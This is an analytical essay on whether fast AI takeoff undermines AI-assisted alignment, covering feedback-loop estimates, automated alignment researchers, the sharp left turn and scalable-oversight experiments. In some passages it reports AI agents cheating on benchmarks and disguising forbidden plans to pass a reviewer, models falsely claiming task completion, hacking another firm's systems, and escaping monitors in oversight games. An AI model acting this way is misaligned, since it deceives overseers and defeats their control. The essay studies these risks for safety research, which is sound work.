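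Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), is one source for figures of this kind. They ran it many times with different random values for the quantities they were unsure of, including how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. To estimate that limit, they asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, and had others review the answers. When a reader challenged this estimate, one of the two researchers agreed that the real uncertainty is much larger than the model's, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. This may matter less than it seems for the window for AI-assisted alignment, because a distant limit lets progress continue for longer, while the window lies near the start of the explosion, when software is still far from most of the proposed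 limits.

Other forecasters expected less. In a METR survey published in August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) estimated the chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Effective computing power combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms, so this is close to the chance that *s* will reach 3. The forecasts predate most of the recent growth in AI-led research.

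The most direct attempt to measure the feedback comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms. Each link in this loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

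(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first term to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. The third term is about 6.5 on a scale derived from Epoch's Capabilities Index. The second term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so on these numbers Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

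To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. The two models are 16 points apart. Early studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive, but Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 reported a fourfold gain. That works out to about 9% per point. An average of 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain.

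This suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but the margin could be larger or smaller than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues think staff probably overstated the fourfold gain, which would put the true figure below 9%. But an average over the whole period hides any recent increase, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The threshold is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues' central estimates of the returns to research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. If those returns are comparable with the first term here, they lower the threshold to between 8% and 13%, and the low end of that range is already below the reported gain. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*,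 also concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI does the research.

Premise 1 does not require self-sustaining acceleration. If AI made research three times as fast and the speed-up then levelled off, *s* would still be 3, and the window would be a third as long as at today's pace. The strength of the feedback determines whether *s* keeps rising during the window.

An acceleration could also stall. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage becomes free, the total cost only halves, and progress slows again unless AI becomes able to improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely. A shortage of computing power could have the same effect, because some algorithmic advances work only at a larger scale, and the hardware takes time to build. Local opposition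 stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If a spurt stalled while AI could help with alignment research, people would have longer to use that help.

Cunningham and colleagues also think AI is more likely to accelerate at first in areas where it can easily check its results, such as coding, mathematics and the improvement of algorithms. This could be bad for alignment, because its results are often hard to judge and capability research would speed up first. But an AI with narrow strengths might lack the broader abilities needed to defeat human oversight, which would leave more time for AI-assisted alignment.

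### What AI can already do for alignment

AI systems are already doing alignment research, while people still direct the field and progress runs at today's pace. The most detailed test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to mitigate ten known alignment failures. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

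For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a fix. Each of the five proposed a training method in a short paper before seeing any results, then used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared the results on a forum so they could build on one another's work. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' test data.

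Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that greatly improved results on one benchmark but didn't change them on another scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

The agents found a fix for every fault. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports that the fixes closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they helped in almost every case. Varied tests were important, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents worked towards a single benchmark.

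Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The human ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150. Giving an agent a human idea to start from did not improve its results.

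Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the agents. The people could not try a method, see what went wrong and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Averages also overstate the agents' lead over the best human proposal. On deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals averaged 20%, but according to Anthropic, Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The experiment shows that AI can search through many plausible fixes cheaply, but not that it has better research judgement than people.

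The experiment closest to the plan for superhuman AI used a weaker model to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Capabilities Index, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158 and had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. These scores cover the same ten faults, so they do not show that the model trained on the best set was nearly as well aligned overall as the released one.

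Results from smaller projects support the same conclusion. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built agents that did better than human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human involvement.

All of these tasks have a measure of success that people chose beforehand. The title of Chen and colleagues' paper, which includes "well-characterized", is narrower and more accurate than that of a blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A fault that first appears in a more capable model has no benchmark, so the agents have nothing to work towards. Other faults may show up only after a model has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment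 may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Rough arithmetic shows how much the length of a training run could matter inside a short window. At half an hour each, 150 training runs take 75 hours in total, and five agents can finish them in a day. If each run took a week, the same five agents would need 30 weeks, longer than the illustrative window at *s* = 5. More machines would help only up to a point, because the agents in the experiment used what they learned from earlier attempts in later ones.

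A monitor also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. Some agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed proposals, though no attempt of either kind ranked in the top three for its fault. The agents often described what they were doing in their reasoning, which the monitor could read. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that future models may be harder to monitor.

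Evidence on more open-ended research is thinner and more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues summarise tests in which AI generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but often failed at complicated debugging. In one set of attempts at autonomous research, the AI's weaknesses included choosing ideas and carrying them out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports faster progress on a narrower skill, reproducing a published paper's results from its code and data. On CORE-Bench, which tests this skill, AI went from about 20% success in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. A model needs this skill before it can do original research, but can have it without being able to come up with original ideas.

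Anthropic's index of its own automation covers all its AI research, not just alignment. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration between people and AI, and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

These signs suggest that the window for AI-assisted alignment has partly opened. AI can do much of the research on faults that people know how to test for, but not yet on the harder questions. Its developers can still oversee it, though imperfectly. For example, Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

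The window for AI-assisted alignment lasts longer if it opens before takeoff starts. Suppose the gap would take two years to cross at today's pace, and takeoff makes progress ten times as fast from the halfway point. The window then lasts 13.2 months, 12 before takeoff and 1.2 after, rather than the 2.4 months it would last if the whole gap were crossed at the faster pace. Fast takeoff doesn't shorten the earlier part of the window, but it compresses the later part, when AI is most useful and hardest to supervise, to about five weeks.

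### Whether useful help comes too late to trust

*Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* argues that even a slow takeoff would not be enough. AI has to become good at alignment research well before it becomes dangerous, but according to the post, it will probably get good at capability research first, because people can specify and check that more easily. The post points out that human researchers have made rapid progress on capability but much less on problems such as prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. Newer evidence weakens this example a little, because Chen and colleagues' agents reduced prompt injection, one of the ten faults in their study, though in a model far smaller than the leading ones.

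The post's deeper worry is that no amount of human-level AI labour may be enough to solve alignment. The problem may be like shifting a very large pile of sand, which enough workers can always do, or there may be rock underneath that only a brilliant new idea can break through. According to the post, Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar view in their book. They expect AI to help people understand what goes on inside a model, but think that only a superhuman AI could solve the whole alignment problem, and that such an AI would already be too dangerous to trust.

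If they are right, *G* differs from one part of the problem to another. It may be large for faults that have good benchmarks, which AI can already work on under supervision. For the hardest part it may be zero or less, which is Carlsmith's case where no sweet spot exists. Today's successes with benchmarks would then be little evidence of whether the plan can solve the whole problem.

Supporters of the plan, including Christiano, reply that each generation of AI need only help with the next. Cotra is fairly optimistic about aligning and controlling AI in this way. Carlsmith adds in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that the first automated researchers could do a huge amount of experimental work on methods for judging alignment research, such as ways to detect scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims). People would then have better ways to check AI's work by the time they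 had to rely on it for harder questions.

This answers the claim that useful AI must already be too dangerous, as long as the steps are small, the first system in the chain is trustworthy, and people know whether each step has succeeded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that people could misjudge whether a step has succeeded even if no AI is trying to deceive them.

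At each step, the plan requires researchers to estimate how likely the next system is to be scheming. They can't measure this directly, because it would be too dangerous to let the system act where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it shows about the system they are about to use. Human judgement on such questions is often wrong. In most sciences a later experiment exposes the mistake, but here researchers may discover it only by releasing a misaligned AI.

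AI could make these mistakes harder to find. Developers train it to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive will tend to be ones reviewers miss. It may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might write a secret test for scheming but give the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People catch many of these cases today because they know the tasks are impossible, but they will not know whether an open research question can be solved.

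A large body of evidence can also be weaker than it looks. Suppose ten papers each give some reason to think the next system is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on one assumption about how AI systems work that has a one-in-ten chance of being false, that chance rises to about one in ten. AI systems with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions when they do research, and they may produce far more papers than people can compare.

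Risks also add up along the chain. If each handover has a 95% chance of going right, ten in a row succeed only about 60% of the time. Splitting the same progress into twice as many steps improves the odds only if it more than halves the risk at each step. Smaller steps should be safer, since each system has less of an advantage over the one that checks it. But each step also needs some human attention, which is limited in a fast takeoff.

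A fast takeoff can therefore defeat the plan without removing the window, if it leaves time for too few checks. In the example with a two-year gap, suppose people spend two weeks reviewing each new generation. At *s* = 3 they have time for about 17 generations. The Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so each generation would be a little under two points ahead of the last, about the same as the gap between Sonnet 5 and the early version of Opus 4.8. At *s* = 10 they have time for only five, each nearly six points ahead of the last, and no experiment described here has tested whether a model can align another model that far above it. To take smaller steps at that speed, people would have to review each generation in less than two weeks or leave more of the checking to AI.

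## Whether today's alignment techniques would still work after a capability jump

The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that present preparation would not apply to the systems a fast takeoff produces. A capability jump is more dangerous for alignment techniques than speed alone, because the new system may work differently from the one before. How well the techniques would still work depends on what has changed.

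### Three kinds of jump

Leo Gao's *takes on takeoff* sorts possible capability jumps into three types: an unexpected breakthrough, a different kind of cognition that starts to work once systems are large enough, and more of the same cognition crossing a threshold.

A breakthrough comes from a technique that nobody had thought of, or that everyone else had been getting wrong. Its likelihood depends on how thoroughly researchers have already searched for good ideas, and Gao is very unsure about that. After a breakthrough, developers could still use methods that don't depend on how a system works inside, such as asking people to rate its answers, running existing tests and limiting its network access. But they would have to check again whether good ratings and test results meant anything, and tools for reading present models' internals would probably be useless until somebody rebuilt them.

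*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan, gives some reasons to think such a breakthrough is unlikely. Companies have built their data centres and trained their staff for the current approach, which is still making progress, and no rival method looks nearly as promising. But the reward for finding a cheaper method grows with the cost of training, which the paper mentions as a consideration that could make a breakthrough more likely.

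A different kind of cognition could appear without any new idea. A known technique that failed in small systems might start to work with far more computing power, or an ordinary training run might produce a network organised in a new way. Gao's example is a model that, past a certain size, begins to search for ways to achieve its own aims and behaves well only because that serves them. Developers might not notice the change, because their procedures would be the same and the results might look as good as before. Researchers could study the new kind of cognition early if they knew what it would be, but many ideas fail at today's scale, and Gao thinks it is very hard to tell which will succeed at a larger one.

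More of the same cognition can also have abrupt effects. Suppose that as models grow, their concepts drift slowly away from human ones. This makes little difference for a long time, but past some threshold, training that used to produce honest answers starts to produce answers that only seem honest to people. Behaviour changes a lot even though the internal structure changes little. Some techniques would fail, but Gao thinks there may be invariants, features that stay the same on both sides of the threshold, that researchers could rely on. One might be a measure of how far a model's concepts have drifted. If it worked on smaller models, it might also work on larger ones and could give some warning before the threshold.

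Premise 2 is therefore much more plausible for breakthroughs and new kinds of cognition than for thresholds. Even after a breakthrough, some techniques would still work, but most of the reasons for trusting them would be gone.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares has a more specific reason to expect techniques to fail. In 2022 he described a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He imagines a developer that trains AI systems in many games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives that their operators describe in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, and avoid stripping a virtual landscape of its resources. They answer moral questions as well as other questions. The developer concludes that alignment is easy. Then one of the systems becomes good enough at physics, bioengineering and psychology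 to threaten the world, probably without specific training in its most impressive skills. It starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives its operators when that is useful.

Soares argues that abilities generalise because very different tasks reward the same ways of thinking, such as forming accurate beliefs and choosing actions that work. Almost any varied training therefore pushes a system towards them, and he compares this to a well that a system slides into from many starting points. But a good reasoner can pursue almost any goal, so he sees no similar well pulling the system towards the goal its developers had in mind.

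Better reasoning also gives a system grounds for overriding what it learned earlier. Soares expects that training a system to accept shutdown would not survive a capability jump, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off. He thinks training it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely would last, because accurate beliefs are useful for any purpose.

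Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which led them to survive and reproduce well enough before anyone could reason about reproduction. Once humans could reason about it, they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented contraception. Humans also outdid other animals without being able to redesign their own brains, so Soares does not think the sharp left turn requires an AI that improves itself.

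The argument gives a good reason to think that clever systems need not have good goals. It is less convincing that a system that already had good goals would lose them by becoming cleverer. A system that really wanted to help people would have the same reason as any other to protect its aim from change. Soares's argument therefore also depends on the claim that present training produces shallow habits that merely resemble good goals. The evolutionary comparison supports that claim only if AI training resembles evolution in the relevant respects.

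### Whether evolution is a good guide to AI training

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks it does not. In his account, the human jump happened because culture began to preserve some of what people learned. Before that, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died, because only its genes passed to the next generation. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns gets into the culture, culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution does.

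AI developers have no comparable reserve to release, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result. Pope argues that to reproduce the human case, a developer would have to create a learning process whose objective made no mention of human values, give it billions of times more training than the process that designed it, and leave it unsupervised. He considers this a bad way to build AI even for someone who cares only about capability.

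He also rejects the idea that modern humans show what happens when a trained system leaves its training environment. People born today learn from birth in the modern world, not in prehistoric Africa, so a modern human is more like a fresh training run of the same design on different data. That modern humans have different desires from ancient ones is therefore weak evidence about whether a single AI would change its goals when it met a new situation.

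Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI might speed up AI research or gather its own training data in a rapid cycle. He expects alignment techniques to mostly keep working if AI speeds up research. To support this, he lists eight alignment techniques, including training from human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better rules for how much data a model of a given size needs. He doesn't expect a catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 combinations, though some would need ordinary engineering work. Anyone can test this by picking a pair at random. He is more worried about AI that refines its own training data, because models get their values mostly from data and the effects of repeated refinement are hard to predict.

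Pope's objection removes much of the support that evolution gives to the sharp left turn. His list of eleven advances gives weaker grounds for optimism, because all of them improved on an existing way of building AI and none was a jump in the sense used here. The list is therefore good evidence about a fast, continuous takeoff but poor evidence about a discontinuous one. The worry that good reasoning does not produce good goals never depended on evolution.

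### Whether alignment generalises further than capability

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) reverses Soares's claim, arguing that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. In AI training, the component that judges a model's output is often a small addition to the model, yet it works reasonably well. A cautious judge can also treat anything unfamiliar as bad, whereas a system trying to achieve something in an uncertain world has to handle the uncertainty correctly. On this view, an AI will understand human values well before it can do much about them, because its training data is full of people discussing their values.

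The post acknowledges that a powerful system optimising directly against a simpler judge may find outcomes that the judge wrongly approves of. Its author also does not fully understand how to instil values in a system that acts partly from planning and partly from learned habit.

A larger difficulty is that a model can understand values without acting on them. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts that confusion about what people want is not the main obstacle. It argues that neural networks tend towards simple solutions, which helps intelligent behaviour extend to new situations much more than it helps aligned behaviour. A model could thus identify exactly what its supervisors want in every situation it met and still have learned to pursue a different goal. Soares's imaginary developer overlooks this possibility in taking correct answers to moral questions as a sign that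 alignment is easy.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks each side is partly right. People can have preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes, for example, is against making a super-plague, though he has no idea how to make one. Preferences like these, if an AI has firmly adopted them, can guide it well beyond its present abilities, and in this sense alignment generalises further than capabilities. The open question for Byrnes is whether the AI's motivation would stay firm as it changed its own understanding of the world.

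He describes lasting progress as a cycle of generating new ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. Human mathematicians could do this for centuries without a computer to check their proofs, because they had a sense of which ideas made sense. An AI that could do the whole cycle by itself, in any subject, would keep discovering options and concepts that were absent from its training, and each round might change what its goals seemed to mean. People did not want video games or weight-loss drugs before those things existed, and a designer who had studied only prehistoric humans would have struggled to predict either desire.

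Byrnes calls the arrival of this ability the sharp left turn, and argues that good behaviour in AI systems without it does not establish how systems with it will behave. He would bet that the transition will be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years. So a sharp left turn in his sense need not be a jump, and might even happen during a slow takeoff.

Byrnes's account also makes it clearer what to watch for, which is whether AI systems begin to choose for themselves which results matter and keep what they learn. If they do, his argument implies that earlier success with alignment training becomes a much less reliable guide. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments went through a limited version of the cycle, but people had chosen the benchmarks used for selection. If people keep control of selection, his worry has less force, but the research also moves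 at human speed.

### Training from human feedback

In training from human feedback, people say which of a model's answers they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, then train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This produces an aligned system only if the people or the reward model can recognise good answers, and if whatever leads the main model to give good answers in training also leads it to behave well in situations that training never covered.

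A jump threatens both conditions. A reward model built for a weaker system will contain mistakes that the weaker system could not exploit but a much stronger one might. The new abilities may also come from outside the developers' training. Soares points out that humanity's technical knowledge accumulated in its culture rather than its genes. If an AI similarly gained most of its abilities through its own thinking and note-taking, developers who corrected it only through training might be unable to keep up. He makes the same objection to training AI to be truthful, which he says would solve the problem only if something about truthfulness made it more likely than other trained habits to survive the jump. He had seen no good argument that it does.

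If AI progress is fast but has no jump, the main difficulty is collecting human feedback quickly enough. Each generation of models needs ratings for whatever it has newly learned to do, and people can't supply them ten times as fast. They could reuse more of their earlier work if training carried over well from one model to the next, as the fixes did in Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments. Those experiments tested modest steps between language models, so they are relevant to a continuous takeoff but provide little evidence about a jump.

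Training one model on another's output can also pass on faults. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, explains that developers routinely train cheaper models on the output of stronger ones. If the stronger model has an unwanted trait, removing its visibly bad output may not stop the trait from reaching the new model. The trait can survive in subtle patterns in the remaining output, stay hidden until something triggers it, or appear in one student model but not another. In a fast takeoff, AI systems would produce much of the training data for their successors, so a fault could spread through several generations before anyone found it.

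### Scalable oversight

Of all the techniques, scalable oversight, in which weaker supervisors judge stronger systems, depends most explicitly on similarity. The difference in ability at each step must be small enough for the supervisor to judge the system. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises earlier research in which weak language models could judge stronger ones in some settings but failed when the gap was too large.

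In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight fails. They set language models against each other in four games, with one side trying to evade oversight and the other trying to enforce it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In the debate game, a judge who cannot see the source text reads a three-round argument between two models and decides which is right. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for malicious behaviour hidden in a program. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to contain it.

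They scored the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's score is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Each model had a score for general ability, from a public website where people compare models' answers, and separate scores for its skill in each role. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines that relate general ability to skill in each role, and used them to estimate how well a series of overseers could handle a model 400 points above the first one in general ability. (In a direct contest with that gap, the stronger side would win about ten times in eleven.) The estimated success rates were:

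| Game | Successful oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's lead comes mostly from its rules, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The separate scores are more encouraging. On one set of questions, debaters with more general ability were no better at winning, while more capable judges were better at judging. This suggests that a good judge might cope with debaters much stronger than itself. But the debaters were told to oppose each other, and advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

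In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attackers more than the auditors. Stronger attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they were no better at hiding them. Even the strongest attackers did not win much more than half their games against the weakest auditors, so the 10% estimate seems to come more from the fitted lines than from actual matches.

The framework also shows what small steps can achieve. Suppose the target is 2,000 points above the first overseer, and an overseer beats an opponent of equal general ability 99% of the time. Suppose too that skill in both roles rises one point for each point of general ability. The AI at each step, once it has passed, becomes the overseer for the next. The formula then gives these results for an invented game:

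| Number of equal steps | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 20 | 70% |

In this example, oversight is far more likely to succeed with five steps than with one, but only slightly more likely with ten than with five. Beyond ten, extra steps do slight harm because each adds another chance of failure. A fast but continuous takeoff might leave time for five steps instead of ten, which would reduce safety somewhat. A jump leaves only one step, so oversight almost certainly fails.

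Small steps help only when the game favours the overseer against an equally capable opponent. If it favours the opponent, each extra step makes overall failure more likely, and Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best, though it is still unlikely to succeed. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, though real steps may share a flaw, and that any AI that passes is safe to use as the next overseer. Engels and colleagues tested only one step at a time, using models instructed to be deceptive, so the success rates are more useful for understanding the problem than for forecasting.

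### Interpretability and behavioural testing

Interpretability tools, which are used to study what goes on inside a model, work on a new model only if it represents ideas in a form the tools can still decode. Soares imagines scientists who scan the brains of mammals throughout evolution and learn to tell quite well, from the visual cortex, what an animal is seeing. Then one species develops language and abstract mathematics, for which the scanners are of little use. A tool that could still interpret a model after such a change might itself have to be a very capable AI, and people would then need a reason to trust it.

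The comparison applies better to tools than to the methods for making them. Qureshi describes persona vectors, internal patterns that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or maliciousness. Researchers find one by comparing a model's internal state in examples with and without the trait, and can then use it to monitor, strengthen or weaken the trait. A vector from one model might be useless in the next, but researchers could repeat the comparison on the new model, with AI doing much of the work. The method could therefore carry over in a fast, continuous takeoff even if none of the vectors did. It would also fail after a jump, however, if the new system had no single pattern for the trait, or could deceive in ways for which nobody had examples. Pope is otherwise optimistic about transfer but makes an exception for detailed work on internal mechanisms, because different network designs need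 different tools.

Behavioural tests are reliable only if a model acts in use as it does in testing and the tests cover what it can do. A jump can add abilities that no test covers. It can also make a model much better at recognising tests, and then developers may learn nothing from good results about how it behaves elsewhere. Fast progress alone does less harm to testing, since developers can run many tests automatically.

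Developers can also discover what a model can do by releasing it. Shah and colleagues note that many users will probably find an ability even if the company misses it. Release becomes less useful for this in a fast takeoff if companies use their best models internally and replace them before the public sees them. A company could still give outside testers early access, but a small group would probably miss things that millions of users would have found.

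### A plan that assumes continuity

Shah and colleagues state this dependence as an assumption of Google DeepMind's plan. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will grow fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort grow. They don't assume anything about how fast this happens in calendar time. If automation multiplied research effort, ability could rise sharply within months, and they would still call the progress continuous because research effort had risen sharply too. The plan therefore allows for a fast takeoff, but it depends on there being no large jump in ability without a similar jump in these inputs. In a fast takeoff, safety work could keep pace only if AI did most of the intellectual work.

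The plan allows for small surprises, as long as no model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. Surprises must also be rare enough for the company to deal with each one, and must not affect many abilities at once. A sudden gain in one narrow skill is less dangerous because most harmful plans need several skills, and the skills that have not improved will limit the model.

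The evidence for smooth progress is fairly good. Shah and colleagues argue that when thousands of people work on a problem, they divide it into many parts, so a sudden solution to one part seldom advances the whole very far. In one study they cite, researchers predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using only a twentieth of the computing power used to train the model. On some other broad benchmarks, forecasts for models with ten times the computing power were off by up to 20 points. Scores on single tasks sometimes jump, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a rise from chance to above 90%. The two they describe involved roughly a tenfold increase in computing power, so smaller increases might have produced scores in between.

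However, this evidence is about test scores, and alignment could fail while scores rise smoothly. In Gao's case of a new kind of cognition, a model might do slightly better than its predecessor on every benchmark but behave well for quite different reasons. DeepMind's plan needs continuity in whatever determines how alignment training generalises, and there is much less evidence about that. The plan also includes a second line of defence, such as monitoring and restricted access, in case a model is misaligned. These measures depend less on the model's motives, but they still have to suit its abilities.

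The plan also covers only AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. That is reasonable if people and AI can revise the plan as they go. Shah and colleagues accept that they would have to rethink their approach if AI were built in a fundamentally different way.

### Research meant to survive a jump

Some researchers look for results that would apply to any sufficiently capable system, whatever came before it. Soares reviewed a range of research programmes in a follow-up to his post on the sharp left turn, asking whether each would help a system stay aligned through it. He thought most of them ignored the problem or tried to get round it. (He presented many of the programmes through conversations with imaginary versions of their supporters, and warned that he might have misrepresented them.)

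To show how much is missing, Soares describes the task of building an AI that will turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, and keep that aim after its abilities have grown enormously. This task avoids most of the complexity of human values, since diamond is easy to define, and it doesn't require the AI to accept correction. Soares thinks researchers have basically no idea how to do it. They could train a system to make diamonds in many environments, but he expects it would pursue something else once it could think of better options. He would consider it an enormous advance if researchers knew how to keep a very capable system pointed at one thing of their choice.

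Corrigibility researchers aim to build an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. This may be easier than teaching an AI all human values, because an AI does not need a subtle understanding of ethics to defer to its operators. But Soares objects that even a simple goal still has to be instilled successfully. Researchers would have to show how to make deference govern a system's behaviour, and why it would continue to do so once the system had reasons to resist.

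A theory of agency would explain what it means for any system to have beliefs and goals. To be useful after a jump, it would have to let researchers identify an unfamiliar system's goals and change them reliably. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, works on a related idea. He suspects that the structure of the world leads very different minds to form similar concepts. If so, people might be able to find a familiar concept inside an unfamiliar AI and make it the AI's goal. Soares doubts this holds to the extent required, but he praises the proposal because it would solve a large part of the problem if it did. He guessed that at the rate of progress he had seen over the previous decade, work on the foundations of agency would take a century to produce the understanding needed for alignment. Only a handful of people were doing this work, and he thought fifty might do much better.

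Interpretability would also have to achieve far more than it now attempts. Its tools would need to work on difficult concepts in a system that had already changed, and to explain that system well enough for people to redirect it. The system would have to be designed so that they could. Soares is sceptical of all three but still supports the work, because partial success would make other plans more likely to work.

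A formal safety guarantee applies after a capability jump only if its conditions still hold, and those conditions can require the change to be small. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) studies agents in simplified mathematical environments and measures their safety by whether, and how soon, they shut down. It proves that for certain safe agents, a small enough change to the environment will not make them much less safe. In one of the two cases it covers, it also limits how fast safety can decline under somewhat larger changes. These results could be useful in a gradual takeoff, but they don't guarantee safety after a large change.

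According to *The Oversight Game*, the original theory of debate shows that a judge with limited computing time can settle questions much too hard to work out alone if both debaters play perfectly. The proof also requires the debaters to oppose each other, but it does not require them to be only slightly more capable than the judge. Someone would still have to show that a real system met these requirements after a capability jump. Soares himself calls the search for provable guarantees about advanced AI silly.

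Stuart Armstrong, another researcher whose work Soares reviewed, had a similar aim to Soares's. He wanted an AI's goals to be updated as it moved to a richer understanding of the world, so that they kept their intended meaning. After years of work, he concluded that philosophy and mathematics had taken this as far as they could for the time being, and that progress now required experiments. One experiment used pictures of faces with words written on them. If every smiling face in the training data also has the word "happy" on it, a classifier has no way to determine whether people care about the face or the word. When it is given a smiling face with "sad" written on it, it should detect the conflict and ask.

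Soares thought this a sensible precaution that did little for the central problem. Asking about unclear cases is useful only if the system already aims to do what people mean, and the experiment did not show how to give a far more capable system that aim. Armstrong's objection applies to Soares's preferred research too. Experiments can mislead because present models are too weak, but theorists have not seen the system they are preparing for either. They must guess which features of minds will matter in it, and may end up describing an idealised agent that no one ever builds. Soares suggested that the field pursue many more approaches. He doubted each programme that he thought addressed the real problem, but said he would start to think the odds were good if two hundred people were working on a hundred largely unrelated ones.

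## Whether evidence from today's models is irrelevant or only insufficient

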